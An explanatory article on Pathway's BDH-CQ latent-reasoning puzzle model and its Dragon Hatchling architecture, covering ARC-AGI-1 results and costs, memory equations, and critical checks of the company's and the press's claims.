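# BDH-CQ, Pathway's 150-million-parameter model that reasons without writing out its steps

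## What Pathway announced and the ideas needed to follow it

BDH-CQ is an AI model that solves visual puzzles. It infers the rule behind a puzzle from a few worked examples and applies that rule to a new case. It does this by repeated calculation on internal numbers, without writing out any reasoning in words. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) described the model in *BDH-CQ* on 10 August 2026. Their employer, the AI company Pathway, issued a press release the next day.

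The headline result fits in a sentence. With 150 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured grids, at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. At that rate the whole set costs 28 cents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low effort setting, scored 34.2% and by Pathway's reckoning cost about 11 times as much. According to Pathway (2026), this put BDH-CQ beyond the existing frontier of cost and accuracy: no system on the public leaderboard had done as well for the same money or less. (The company's web introduction gives the score as 29.4%. The paper counts 118 puzzles out of 400, which makes 29.5%.)

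Pathway is based in Palo Alto, California, and has Polish roots. Its co-founder and chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, is a complexity scientist with a doctorate on forecasting in maritime trade. Jan Chorowski, the chief technology officer, previously worked at Google Brain. Adrian Kosowski, the chief scientific officer, is a computer scientist who finished a doctorate at 20. All three wrote the paper with six co-authors.

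Pathway started in 2020 with machine learning for logistics and moved all its resources to new architectures in the first half of 2024, according to XYZ's *Pathway wants to rewrite the economics of AI*. Głowacka (2026) reports in *Spółka polskich naukowców wyceniona na 500 mln USD* that the company had earlier raised $4.5 million in 2022 and $10 million in 2024. On the day of the press release, Pathway (2026) also announced new funding at a valuation of $500 million, which brought its seed funding to $30 million. Most of the new capital is for computing power. In the same post, Pathway names Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer (the design behind most language models), as a research adviser. Kaiser is also one of the people who reproduced the puzzle score.

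### What Pathway released, and what it kept

Pathway released a paper and a set of benchmark results, but not a model that anyone can download or sign up to use.

The paper describes the computation in general terms but leaves out most of what an engineer would need to rebuild it. Engdahl and colleagues write that dimensions, exact update rules and implementation details "remain proprietary", as does the full training recipe. Two outside researchers, who are also co-authors, tested the running system by sending it puzzles and grading the answers, without access to the weights (the file of learned parameters). In its introduction to the result, Pathway invites others to get in touch if they want to validate the score through an API, a connection for sending requests to the model. It also invites "design partners", companies that would work with it to find uses for the technology.

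Little had changed by December 2026. The announcements on Pathway's website, which run to 20 November, list talks, podcasts and press coverage, but no release of BDH-CQ's weights or code and no public API. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, found no public pricing for the BDH line. It says Pathway sells through design partnerships, enterprise deployments and a proof-of-concept programme with Amazon's cloud business.

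BDH, short for Dragon Hatchling, is the architecture family that Pathway published in September 2025, and BDH-CQ is one system in that family. The public code is for the 2025 architecture, though the similar names make it easy to mistake for BDH-CQ. Ecosyste.ms' *Baby Dragon Hatchling (BDH)* lists the repository as open since 30 September 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. People do use the code. For CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026), an independent developer trained a 25-million-parameter BDH on Polish text, and it produced grammatically plausible sentences. According to the note, this small language model is not the puzzle solver, BDH-CQ, and the developer never ran it on ARC-AGI. Outsiders can therefore study the family, but they cannot rerun the August result without Pathway's help.

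### Why written reasoning costs money and time

Most of today's language models are Transformers. A Transformer works on tokens, which are fragments of text about four characters long, and produces its output one token at a time. For each new token, it runs a calculation through the whole network and uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier tokens. Attention gives the word "bark" one meaning near "dog" and another near "tree", an example from Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. The network's parameters determine how it uses the information from earlier tokens. Live Science mentions Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, 2,700 times as many as BDH-CQ.

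Training sets a model's parameters, which normally stay fixed afterward. The model can still learn a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. For example, if the input contains three made-up words with their plurals, then a fourth word alone, the model will often produce the right plural. Researchers call this in-context learning. It matters here because every ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, which a solver must learn from the examples alone.

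Even when a model knows what to do, it needs intermediate steps to solve a hard problem. Language models usually take these steps in a chain of thought, writing out their reasoning as text before they answer. Engdahl and colleagues say that training on problems with checkable answers has made this method "increasingly powerful", through long traces in which models check themselves and change strategy.

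Writing out reasoning takes computation and time. Every reasoning token requires a full pass through the network, so when a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a ten-token answer, about 99% of its output is text that the user may never read. Attention adds to the computation. If each token draws on all earlier ones, 1,000 tokens involve roughly 500,000 pairings and 2,000 tokens roughly two million, so doubling the length quadruples this part of the work. This growth is quadratic, although Live Science at one point calls it exponential. The model also has to generate the tokens one at a time, so extra hardware does little to reduce the wait.

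Pathway pursues an alternative called latent reasoning. "Latent" refers to the internal numbers a network computes between input and output. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reduces those numbers to a single token at each step and feeds the token back in. A latent reasoner instead transforms its internal state repeatedly and turns only the final state into an answer. This could let it carry more information from one step to the next. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas a state made of thousands of numbers can hold far more, including several half-finished guesses at once. In the XYZ interview, Stamirowska compares this to a chess player who weighs several lines of play without putting them into words.

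That last advantage has so far been argued only for latent reasoning in general. Engdahl and colleagues support it by citing theory and experiments on other models. Their own tests of BDH-CQ record finished grids, which can't show whether the model was considering several hypotheses at once.

More internal loops take more processor time, which is what Pathway's cost figure measures, although memory use can stay fixed because the state does not grow. Live Science suggests that 200 loops would in theory take about the same memory and power as 20, but that comparison leaves out processor time. When Engdahl and colleagues turned the model's reasoning effort down from high to low, cost fell by 22% and the score dropped from 29.5% to 21%.

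Stamirowska objects to chain of thought for more than its expense. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, Stamirowska describes it as glued on top of a Transformer, a design that Pathway considers unsuited to handling time or learning from experience. The team saw memory and context as the bottlenecks in 2023 and 2024, and only later concluded that reasoning "shouldn't just be linguistic".

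### One puzzle, step by step

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how many it already has. The first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles require almost no factual knowledge and no language. People find them easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and together solved every one.

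The paper's illustration is puzzle 0520fde7. Each input is a grid three cells high and seven wide. A grey column down the middle separates two three-by-three panels, in which some cells are blue and the rest are black. The output is a three-by-three grid with some cells red.

The solver gets three demonstrations, each an input with its correct output. In the first, the left panel has blue cells at top left, centre and bottom left. The right panel has blue cells at top middle and all along the middle row. The output has one red cell, in the centre. Several rules would fit this demonstration, including one that always turns the centre red. The second demonstration rules that one out, because its output leaves the centre black and has red in three other places. The rule that fits all three demonstrations is that a cell turns red when the matching cells in both panels are blue.

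The query, a new input without its output, comes next. Its left panel has blue in the four corners and the centre. The right panel has blue at both ends of the top and middle rows and in the middle of the bottom row. Only the two top corners are blue in both panels, so the answer is a grid with those two cells red and the other seven black.

The solver gets no mention of overlap, no hint that the grey column is a divider and not part of the picture, and no explanation of why the output should be red. The solver has to work out which features matter as well as what to do with them. If even one cell is wrong, the whole grid counts as wrong.

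Puzzle 0520fde7 comes from the benchmark's training set, which Pathway used to train BDH-CQ, so it shows the format but isn't evidence of what the model can do. The reported score comes from the separate set of 400 evaluation puzzles. A few have more than one query, so there are 419 test inputs.

The score is a "pass@2", meaning that a system may submit two answers and gets credit if either is right. This is the leaderboard's convention. The system ranks its candidates and submits up to two of them, without feedback on whether the first is correct. If only the first answer counted, the score would be 97 puzzles out of 400, or about 24%.

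### What the headlines got wrong

TechRadar's headline, *11X cheaper than ChatGPT*, is typical of the coverage. TechRadar explains in the article that the comparison is with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at low effort on one puzzle benchmark. Luna scored higher, and it was far from the strongest system available. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reach 97–98% on ARC-AGI-1, at 50 to 60 cents per task. The factor of 11 also compares a cost that Pathway calculated from hardware time with a price that OpenAI charges, so the two figures are less directly comparable than the headline suggests.

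Engdahl and colleagues trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style grid puzzles, and it answers with grids. It cannot chat. Pathway's introduction describes it as "specialized for this kind of visual reasoning" and acknowledges that the commercial models on the leaderboard are general-purpose systems. XYZ, however, writes that the model "can still respond in natural language" and quotes Stamirowska on the "combination of linguistic and visual reasoning" that it demonstrates. The paper reports no test in which BDH-CQ reads or writes a sentence. It mentions language as a direction for later work, and the press release lists a large language model with latent reasoning among the things Pathway plans to build. Other BDH models do handle text, as the Polish experiment shows, which may explain the confusion.

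Luna needs the broad knowledge of a general assistant, from grammar to geography, and its users pay for that even when the task is a nine-cell grid. A specialist that costs less than Luna on its one task is therefore less surprising than a cheaper ChatGPT would be. The result is still not trivial, because BDH-CQ has only 150 million parameters and each puzzle has a new rule.

### A modest claim and a bold one

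Along with its puzzle score, Pathway makes a broader claim, in both a modest and a much stronger form. In the introduction, it makes the modest claim that architecture "can be another important lever alongside model scale, data, and inference compute". It also accepts that longer reasoning traces and enormous computing budgets "will continue to produce remarkable systems".

Stamirowska's statement in the press release is much bolder: "The bottleneck was never intelligence. It was design." The funding announcement from the same day goes further, saying that scaling has hit "an invisible, structural wall".

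To support the modest claim, Pathway would only need to show that a change of design brings gains in accuracy or efficiency that the same effort put into size, data or computing time would not. The bold claim is about AI as a whole, so it would need results from well beyond coloured grids.

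## The Dragon Hatchling architecture and its earlier results

BDH began as a design for language models eleven months before the puzzle result. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) wanted a network that runs on ordinary AI hardware, predicts text about as well as a Transformer, and can be understood as a web of neurons and synapses. All five authors work at Pathway, and four later co-wrote the BDH-CQ paper.

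The design has two forms. The first is a graph in which individual neurons send signals along connections. The second, BDH-GPU, does a closely related computation with a few large matrices (tables of numbers) that graphics processors can handle quickly. The earlier experiments used BDH-GPU, so "BDH" below means that version unless the text specifies the graph.

The 2025 equations are also the closest thing to a public description of BDH-CQ's internal workings. Engdahl and colleagues present linear attention, the kind of memory BDH uses, as the simplest special case of BDH-CQ's memory.

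### A wide layer and a narrow channel

A neural network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the 25-million-parameter Transformer that Kosowski and colleagues used for comparison, the list has 480 entries. In a BDH of the same size it has 32,768, and the researchers call each entry a neuron. A neuron's value is never negative, and in a typical trained model only about 5% of neurons are active, meaning above zero, at any moment. (The paper gives that figure for one neuron vector in one passage and for a second vector in another; both appear in the equations below.) The researchers did not penalise activity during training, so they attribute the sparsity to the design.

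Direct connections between all pairs of neurons would take 32,768 × 32,768 weights, more than a billion. BDH instead compresses the 32,768 values to 256 and expands them again, which is called a low-rank connection. The model needs only three large matrices, one that compresses and two that expand. Each holds 256 × 32,768 weights, so together they hold 25.2 million parameters, nearly all of the model's total. To build a bigger BDH, the researchers add neurons and keep the compressed size at 256. The compression loses detail and adds noise to the expanded values. Setting negative results to zero removes some of that noise.

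Every layer of BDH uses the same three matrices. Most Transformers have separate weights for each layer and use each weight once per token, while an eight-layer BDH uses each weight eight times. Sharing weights reduces the number of parameters without reducing the arithmetic. Unless the software skips the silent neurons, an eight-layer BDH with 25 million parameters does roughly eight times as much multiplication by weights per token as a Transformer of the same size. This affects any comparison between BDH and another model with the same number of parameters.

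### One token through one layer

For a single token in a single layer, the computation comes down to four lines:

```
v      = LN(E y_prev)               message
x      = x_prev + ReLU(Dx v)        residual path
y      = ReLU(Dy LN(ρ x)) ⊙ x       read and gate
ρ_next = (ρ + v xᵀ) U               memory write
```

The subscript "prev" marks a value from the previous layer for the same token. ρ is the layer's memory after processing the earlier tokens, and ρ_next is the updated memory used for the next token. Kosowski and colleagues write the same thing with numbered tokens and layers, and merge the first line into the others.

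| Symbol | Meaning | Size in the 25-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | the two neuron vectors, with no negative entries | 32,768 each |
| v | the compressed message between neurons | 256 |
| E | learned matrix that compresses (the encoder) | 256 × 32,768 |
| Dx, Dy | learned matrices that expand (the decoders) | 32,768 × 256 each |
| ρ | the memory or state, separate for each layer | 256 × 32,768 |
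| U | a fixed rule that fades or rotates old entries, so that age matters | 32,768 × 32,768, nearly all zeros |
| LN | layer normalisation: subtract the average, divide by the spread | |
| ReLU | replace negative numbers with zero | |
| ⊙ | multiply entry by entry | |
| xᵀ | x laid on its side, so that v xᵀ is a full grid of products | |

Suppose the model works on single letters and has just read "ca" when a "t" arrives. A lookup table turns the "t" into 256 numbers, which serve as v in the first layer. The matrix Dx expands them into 32,768 values, and ReLU keeps only the positive ones, which correspond to the neurons that respond to a "t". The layer adds these values to x, which starts at zero. In later layers, x holds what the previous layers contributed. Engineers call this a residual path because each layer adds to x without overwriting it.

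The layer then reads from memory by multiplying ρ by x. This produces 256 numbers that blend the messages left by earlier letters, each weighted in proportion to how strongly its active neurons overlap with the current ones. Dy expands the blend to full width, and the layer multiplies the result by x, entry by entry. This multiplication acts as a gate, so a neuron is active in y only if the current token has activated it and the memory also supports it.

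To write to memory, the layer multiplies every entry of v by every entry of x and adds the resulting grid to ρ. The read uses ρ from before this write, so it cannot return what the layer stores for the current "t". E then compresses y into a new v for the next layer, which repeats these steps with the same three learned matrices but its own memory. After the last layer, one more small matrix turns v into a score for each possible next letter.

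The published code carries v, rather than x, from layer to layer as the running total, and it normalises in different places. Kosowski and colleagues say the design leaves some flexibility here.

### A memory made of sums

A Transformer stores a key, which works as a label, and a value, which is the content, for each token. To process a later token, it compares that token's query with all the stored keys and takes a weighted mix of the values. This store, or cache, grows with every token. BDH instead adds each new key-value pair into one grid of fixed size and doesn't keep the pairs separately. Researchers call this linear attention. In BDH, the keys and queries are the wide vectors x, and the values are the narrow messages v.

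A miniature version shows what this gains and what it loses. Take two values, v₁ = (10, 0) and v₂ = (0, 10), and store them under keys k₁ and k₂, each of length one. The memory is the sum of two outer products (grids of every value entry times every key entry):

```
M    = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ
M k₁ = v₁ (k₁·k₁) + v₂ (k₂·k₁) = v₁ + (k₂·k₁) v₂
```

The dot stands for the inner product, which measures how similar two vectors of length one are. If the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their inner product is 0. M then has rows (10, 0) and (0, 10), and reading with k₁ returns (10, 0), exactly the value stored with k₁.

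If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), it still has length one, but its inner product with k₁ is 0.6. The rows of M become (10, 0) and (6, 8), and reading with k₁ returns (10, 6), which is the wanted value plus 0.6 times the other one. Nothing in M shows which part of the result came from the other value.

A Transformer can avoid this problem because it still has both keys. It compares the query with each key, gets scores of 1 and 0.6, and can widen the gap between them before mixing the values. If it multiplies the scores by ten and applies the usual exponential weighting, v₁ gets about 98% of the weight and the answer is close to (9.8, 0.2). A linear memory doesn't store the keys separately, so they have to be dissimilar from the start.

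BDH's wide, mostly inactive layer helps here. Because no neuron goes negative, overlaps cannot cancel out, and two keys have an inner product of zero only if no neuron is active in both. If each key activates a random half of the neurons, all equally strongly, two keys share about half their active neurons and their inner product is about 0.5. If each activates 5%, it falls to about 0.05. The layer's width makes such sparsity practical, because 5% of 32,768 neurons is still about 1,600, enough for a rich description of the input, while 5% of the Transformer's 480 would be 24.

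### How much the state can hold

Even small overlaps between keys add up as more items are stored. If the keys are random with 5% of neurons active, and the stored values are equally strong and point in unrelated directions, the interference after t items is about 0.05 × √t times the size of the value being retrieved. It becomes as large as the value itself at 400 items, or at four items if half the neurons are active. This is a simplified calculation, because training can produce better keys than random ones, and the normalisation and ReLU steps remove some of the interference.

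Kosowski and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of facts linear attention can tell apart grows at least as fast as √n and at best in proportion to n, where n is the number of neurons. The faster rate requires keys that are only weakly correlated, while the slower one holds for nearly all inputs without that assumption. For 32,768 neurons, √n is about 181, but the theorem gives only growth rates, so this is not an estimate of how many facts the model can distinguish. The proof also uses randomly constructed keys, so it shows what the mechanism could do rather than what any trained BDH achieves.

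In the same paper, they also found that over long inputs they had to fade earlier entries to stop stale context from adding too much noise to the memory. Fading these entries is one of the functions of U.

Pathway's *Infinite Context Window* makes a bolder marketing claim, that "BDH's context is infinitely long". The equations set no limit on how much the model can read, but they don't show how much it still remembers. As evidence of memory, Pathway offers a figure from the 2025 paper, in which a small BDH reads a pattern that repeats every 77 letters, made up of a fixed opening and then one random eight-letter word eight times over. In the second layer, between 4% and 7.5% of neurons were active while the word was new, and about 2.5% once it had become predictable. Fewer neurons are therefore active when there is less to learn, which is a nice property, but the experiment does not test recall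 over long distances.

A fixed-size state can still be large. The 25-million-parameter BDH has 8.4 million memory entries per layer, or 67 million across eight layers, more than twice its number of parameters. The comparison Transformer stores 8,640 numbers per token (a key and a value of 480 numbers in each of nine layers), so its cache is smaller than BDH's state until the input reaches about 7,800 tokens. When training on short inputs, the researchers compare tokens pairwise, as a Transformer does, instead of building the state. They recommend building it as a running sum for inputs longer than roughly 4,096 tokens.

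### The brain analogy

In the graph form, each pair of neurons has a number σ(i, j), the strength of the synapse between them. When neuron i is active in y and neuron j then becomes active in x, σ(i, j) increases by the product of the two activities. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule of this kind in 1949, often taught as "neurons that fire together wire together". The outer product applies this rule to all pairs at once. Some of these synapses track recognisable topics, such as currencies.

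BDH-GPU stores σ only in compressed form, as its memory ρ. E reduces the 32,768 rows of σ to 256, so ρ is 128 times smaller. Kosowski and colleagues show that the graph and matrix forms are the same model without the normalisation steps, but they also report that the model generally doesn't train without any normalisation.

The Hebbian rule applies only to the short-term memory, which starts empty with each new input. The model's lasting knowledge is stored in E, Dx and Dy, which are learned through backpropagation, the standard training method. Backpropagation traces each prediction error backward through the network and adjusts every parameter a little. Few neuroscientists would expect a brain to use this procedure.

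The researchers retrained BDH on translation after blocking the error signal from travelling back in time, from a word to the earlier words in the model's memory. They measured the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the character that actually came next, so lower is better. Their fully trained translation model reaches about 0.36 on English output, and a model that only knows English and ignores the foreign sentence gets about 0.65. With this signal blocked, the losses were between 0.75 and 1.05. The model could still produce language of a sort, but it no longer connected words across languages.

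Kosowski and colleagues built an artificial network that predicts text well and whose moment-to-moment operation neurons could in principle carry out. This is not enough to support their conclusion that Hebbian learning is "plausibly needed" for reasoning in the brain. Testing whether neurons do carry out this operation would require brain data, and the paper contains none. They suggest grounding the work in neuroscience as a next step.

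### Language modelling against GPT-2

Kosowski and colleagues' main claim in their 2025 paper is that BDH rivals Transformers of the GPT-2 type (OpenAI's 2019 design) between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The comparison they document in detail covers six sizes from 25 to 800 million parameters. They trained both kinds of model on European Parliament transcripts in English, Polish and Czech, arranged as a continuous stream with a translation after each sentence. The input was raw bytes, which for English means single letters. Each model was trained on 1.2 billion bytes, about three passes through the data, under the same training regime. The Transformers carried over a cache of the last 4,096 tokens, and the researchers tuned them separately at each size to limit overfitting.

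Loss fell steadily with size for both designs. The model that matched the Transformer at every size was BDH-GPU′, a variant of the one in the equations above with additional gates and with predictions combined from all the layers. For the plain version, the authors claim only that it "generally compares favorably". They also report that BDH improves faster per byte of training data, which may partly reflect the eightfold reuse of its weights. The models were matched by parameter count, so they did not necessarily use equal computation.

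The data were also thin for the larger models. At 800 million parameters, each model had read one and a half bytes per parameter, all of it parliamentary prose. And loss is a narrow measure: two models can predict the next letter equally well and differ a great deal in what they can do. What the comparison does establish is that this rather odd design trains without trouble and keeps pace with a 2019 Transformer at modest scale. That was far from guaranteed. (In the August 2026 press release, Pathway mentions early experiments at up to 600 billion parameters, without giving results.)

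Another experiment relied on the fact that a BDH grows in only one dimension. The researchers trained a 19-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, made two copies, and continued training one on French and the other on Portuguese. They then joined the copies' neurons side by side and averaged the few remaining parameters. With no further training, the resulting 38-million-parameter model translated French into English with a loss of 0.40, against 0.36 for the French specialist. It did much worse from English into French, with a loss of 0.77 against 0.31, and produced output such as "C'está uma declaração clare", which isn't a valid sentence in any language. The researchers report that a little extra training on all the language pairs fixed this.

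### Training runs outside Pathway

The Polish model of August 2026 is the best documented attempt by an outsider to train a BDH. Kacper Wikiel developed it, according to CodeSOTA's *BDH-25M-PL training baseline*. It has the dimensions used above, with 32,768 neurons, a channel of 256, eight layers and 25.3 million parameters. Wikiel started from Pathway's public code, followed the training settings in the paper, and trained the model on 100 million bytes of Polish text for 10,000 steps.

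Validation loss, measured on text held back from training, fell from 5.6, about what random guessing among 256 possible bytes would give, to 1.41. At that loss, the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely bytes. SlayerLab's *BDH-25M-PL*, the model's description on the sharing site Hugging Face, calls it undertrained and estimates that good quality at this size would take 0.5 to 2 billion tokens. The run confirms that the public code works for someone other than its authors and on a different language. It adds no evidence for or against the claim of parity with GPT-2, because no Transformer was trained the same way for comparison.

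A second experiment from the same group does include other architectures, and its result looks impressive. SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines* compares BDH with a GPT-style Transformer and three designs with fixed-size memories, at 25, 50 and 100 million parameters. BDH has the lowest loss at all three sizes. At 25 million parameters, its loss is 2.60, compared with 3.24 for the next best model.

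The losses are far too high for this ranking to mean much. In the original paper, a loss of about 2.4 corresponds to a letter-bigram model, which predicts each letter from only the previous one. None of the SlayerLab models reached that level in their 4,000 training steps, so the ranking compares them before they had learned much about language. The 100-million-parameter BDH also did slightly worse than the small one. Kosowski and colleagues trained for longer and found no gap nearly that large.

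### Sudoku Extreme

On 17 March 2026, Pathway (2026) announced that a BDH model had solved 97.4% of the puzzles in Sudoku Extreme, a collection of roughly 250,000 very hard Sudokus. The model had one attempt at each puzzle, wrote no chain of thought and did not backtrack by undoing part of a solution to try another. Such puzzles are difficult for a system that commits to one token after another, because an early wrong digit may not lead to a contradiction until much later.

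The score comes from Pathway's internal data. The company did not disclose the model's size, its training data, or how it separated training puzzles from test puzzles. The last omission matters most because the benchmark has one unchanging set of rules. The announcement also contrasts BDH with "leading LLMs" that score 0%. Those scores come from another group's paper and are for o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, general-purpose language models that were about a year old when Pathway published. Pathway notes that a language model can write a short program to solve Sudokus, but it regards this as evading the test.

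The Sudoku result came from an earlier system built from BDH layers, not from BDH-CQ. Engdahl and colleagues say this system keeps refining a representation of the grid until it satisfies the constraints, and they present BDH-CQ as an extension of that work. The two systems are easy to confuse because Pathway's home page, *The Post-Transformer era starts here*, shows the Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1 scores side by side under the name BDH. Sacra mistakenly credits both scores to BDH-CQ. Unlike an ARC solver, a Sudoku solver can learn the rules once, during training. A high Sudoku score therefore supports the idea that BDH layers can work through constraints internally, but it doesn't show whether they can learn from examples.

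In the March announcement, Pathway also says that BDH learns from every interaction and can reach the level of an advanced beginner at a new game in as little as 20 minutes. It describes no experiment to support either claim. In the equations published in 2025, only the state changes during use, and Kosowski and colleagues leave open how a model would transfer what it has learned into its permanent weights.

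### BABILong

The remaining figure is 95% accuracy at 32,000 tokens on BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts, and its origin is unclear. Sacra attributes it to BDH-CQ, but Engdahl and colleagues report no such test, and neither the August press release nor the home page mentions one. BABILong also consists of English prose, not grids. If the figure is genuine, it most likely comes from a BDH language model that Pathway has not described publicly.

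The benchmark scatters short factual sentences, such as who went to which room, through the text of old books. The model must answer a question that depends on one or more of these facts. According to *BABILong*, part of the documentation for the LOOM-Scope testing toolkit, the ready-made versions run up to 10 million tokens, so 32,000 is towards the short end. The 20 kinds of task include finding a single fact, chaining several together, counting and deduction.

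Without a protocol, readers can't tell whether 95% is an average over all 20 tasks or the score on the easiest one, or whether the model was fine-tuned, meaning trained further for the task at hand. *BABILong* reports that popular language models effectively use only 10–20% of their context, and that the best results came from fine-tuned Transformers with a recurrent memory, some of which handled 50 million tokens. A fine-tuned BDH scoring 95% would join a group of specialised models that already do well. The same score from a general model without fine-tuning would be much more impressive.

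BABILong also suits a fixed-size memory better than most long-text tasks do, because only a few facts matter and the rest is padding. Kosowski and colleagues observed that only a small fraction of input tokens significantly change the state in BDH's middle layers, which helps on this kind of test. A text in which every sentence mattered would put much more strain on the memory's limited capacity.

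## How the model learns a rule from examples and works out an answer

BDH-CQ has to get a puzzle's rule from the demonstrations before it can do anything with the query. It does the two jobs in separate stages, which Engdahl and colleagues describe in four equations:

```
(1)  S_t     = U_θ(S_{t−1}, D_t)    t = 1, …, K      read a demonstration into memory
(2)  H_0     = E_θ(x*, S_K)                          encode the query
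(3)  H_{r+1} = F_θ(H_r, S_K)        r = 0, …, R−1    refine the workspace
(4)  ŷ       = G_θ(H_R)                              decode the answer
```

| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-panel puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| D_t | demonstration number t, an input grid with its output grid | a grid with two panels and its red-and-black answer |
| K | number of demonstrations | 3 |
| S_t | the recurrent memory after t demonstrations | S_3 once the model has read all three |
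| x* | the query | the fourth two-panel grid |
| H_r | the latent workspace after r refinement steps | undisclosed |
| R | number of refinement steps | undisclosed |
| ŷ | the predicted output grid | nine cells |
| θ | the learned parameters | the same 150 million as for every other puzzle |
| U, E, F, G | the functions that update, encode, refine and decode | undisclosed |

Some of these letters meant something else in the 2025 equations, where U faded old memory entries and E compressed the neuron layer. Here, each letter in the last row stands for a whole function, which may contain many layers.

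### Reading the demonstrations

For each demonstration, U takes the current memory and the new input-output pair, and returns an updated memory of the same size. The model can therefore read any number of demonstrations without using more memory, according to *Pathway’s brain-inspired architecture development on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, an AWS Machine Learning Blog post that a Pathway employee co-wrote.

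In the simplest version of equation 1, the model adds a term to the memory for each demonstration, computed from that demonstration alone: S_t = S_{t−1} + U_θ(D_t). This is linear attention, as in BDH. The order of the demonstrations makes no difference in this version, and what the model stores for the second cannot depend on the first. The general equation removes both restrictions because U also receives the old memory.

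A model can correct its existing memory when it stores something new. Take the miniature memory from the BDH equations, with the value (10, 0) stored under the key (1, 0), and suppose the model has to store (0, 10) under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8). Reading with the new key already returns (6, 0), so if the model simply adds the new pair, a later read with that key gives (6, 10). Under what researchers call the delta rule, the model instead writes only the difference between the new value and what the key already returns, which is (−6, 10), and the read gives exactly (0, 10). This makes the older item less accurate, because its key now returns (6.4, 6), which is further from (10, 0) than the (10, 6) that plain addition would leave. Engdahl and colleagues mention "linear correction rules" as the wider family but do not disclose which rule BDH-CQ uses.

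The query does not appear in equation 1, so what the model keeps from the demonstrations cannot depend on the query. When the query arrives, BDH-CQ has only what S_K retains of the demonstrations, whereas a Transformer with the whole puzzle in its context can look back at any cell of any demonstration. One advantage of BDH-CQ's approach is that when a puzzle has two queries, the same memory could in principle be used for both.

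### Working on the query

E combines the query with the finished memory to produce the first workspace, H_0. The model then applies F to the workspace R times, and G turns the last workspace into a grid. As with BDH's shared layers, extra steps add computation but no parameters. The equations contain no test for when to stop, which fits Live Science's description of a pre-set number of loops. Some other solvers do have such a test. HRM, a small recursive model examined in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, produces a provisional grid and a score after each burst of computation, and the score determines whether it continues.

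The memory S_K stays constant throughout the second stage, and F receives it at every step. This is the main practical reason to keep memory and workspace separate. If one state held both, each refinement would overwrite part of the model's record of the demonstrations, and an early mistake could destroy the evidence needed to correct it. G receives only the workspace, so anything the answer depends on must be in it by the last step.

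That argument rests on the equations, though. Engdahl and colleagues say only that the two states have "different conceptual roles", with memory changing as evidence comes in and the workspace carrying the current computation. They report no experiment that merged the two to see what was lost.

### The two-panel puzzle, as an illustration

This example shows how puzzle 0520fde7, with its grey divider and its rule about cells that are blue in both panels, might go through the two stages. The contents of S and H below are invented, because Engdahl and colleagues do not show them for any puzzle.

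After the first demonstration, S_1 might hold traces of both the overlap rule and the rule that always turns the centre red. In S_2 only the overlap rule would remain, and the third demonstration would strengthen it. E would then encode the query, perhaps as the colours of both panels arranged by position. One application of F could match each cell on the left with its counterpart on the right, a later one could mark the pairs in which both are blue, and the remaining steps could resolve uncertain cells. G would produce nine cells, with the two top corners red.

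The real computation may look nothing like this. The memory might hold only fragments of the demonstrations, which F compares with the query, rather than a rule. Engdahl and colleagues point out that a correct rule applied incompletely looks the same in the finished grids as a narrower rule applied completely. BDH-CQ also does poorly on new puzzles that combine panels, so a run this smooth isn't typical.

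### The same puzzle in a chain of thought

A language model could receive the puzzle as text, with one token per cell. The four inputs have 21 cells each and the three known outputs have nine each, which makes 111 tokens, not counting separators. The model might write that the grey column separates two panels and list the blue cells in each. It might then propose that the centre always turns red, reject this after checking the second demonstration, and move on to the overlap rule.

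If the reasoning takes 500 tokens, the model runs its whole network 500 times before it starts on the answer. On each run, every attention layer also reads the stored keys and values of all the tokens so far, which grow from 111 at the start to 610 by the end. That adds up to about 180,000 reads per layer. Providers usually bill reasoning as output, so the customer pays for 509 tokens to get a nine-cell answer.

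BDH-CQ instead passes the entire workspace from one application of F to the next. The steps must still run in order because H_5 depends on H_4. Latent reasoning therefore saves time only if the model needs fewer steps than a language model needs tokens, or if each step takes less time than generating a token.

Fewer steps might be enough because a continuous state can carry much more than a token. A language model that writes "the centre turns red" after the first demonstration has put one guess into its text, and it has to write a correction to change course. A vector can contain two guesses at once, say 0.6 of the direction for one and 0.4 of the direction for the other, and later steps can shift the balance. Engdahl and colleagues cite theoretical work by Zhu and colleagues on a more clear-cut case, determining whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another.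 There, a continuous state can hold several frontiers of the search and extend them all together. Written text also has advantages. Another theoretical paper they cite finds that random sampling of tokens gives a model natural ways to count and sample approximately.

At each step, a Transformer produces a token and caches numbers from every layer, which later tokens can read. *Recycler* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, describes the token as all that survives ordinary decoding. That is not quite right, but what the top layers have worked out can get back to the bottom layer only as a token. *Recycler* feeds the previous token's internal state into the next step along with the token. The team reports that the resulting models beat others with two to three times as many parameters, which suggests that some of what ordinary decoding discards is useful.

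For BDH-CQ itself, the AWS Machine Learning Blog article claims that "communities of neurons can represent different candidate solutions", but it gives no measurement.

### Learning without changing the parameters

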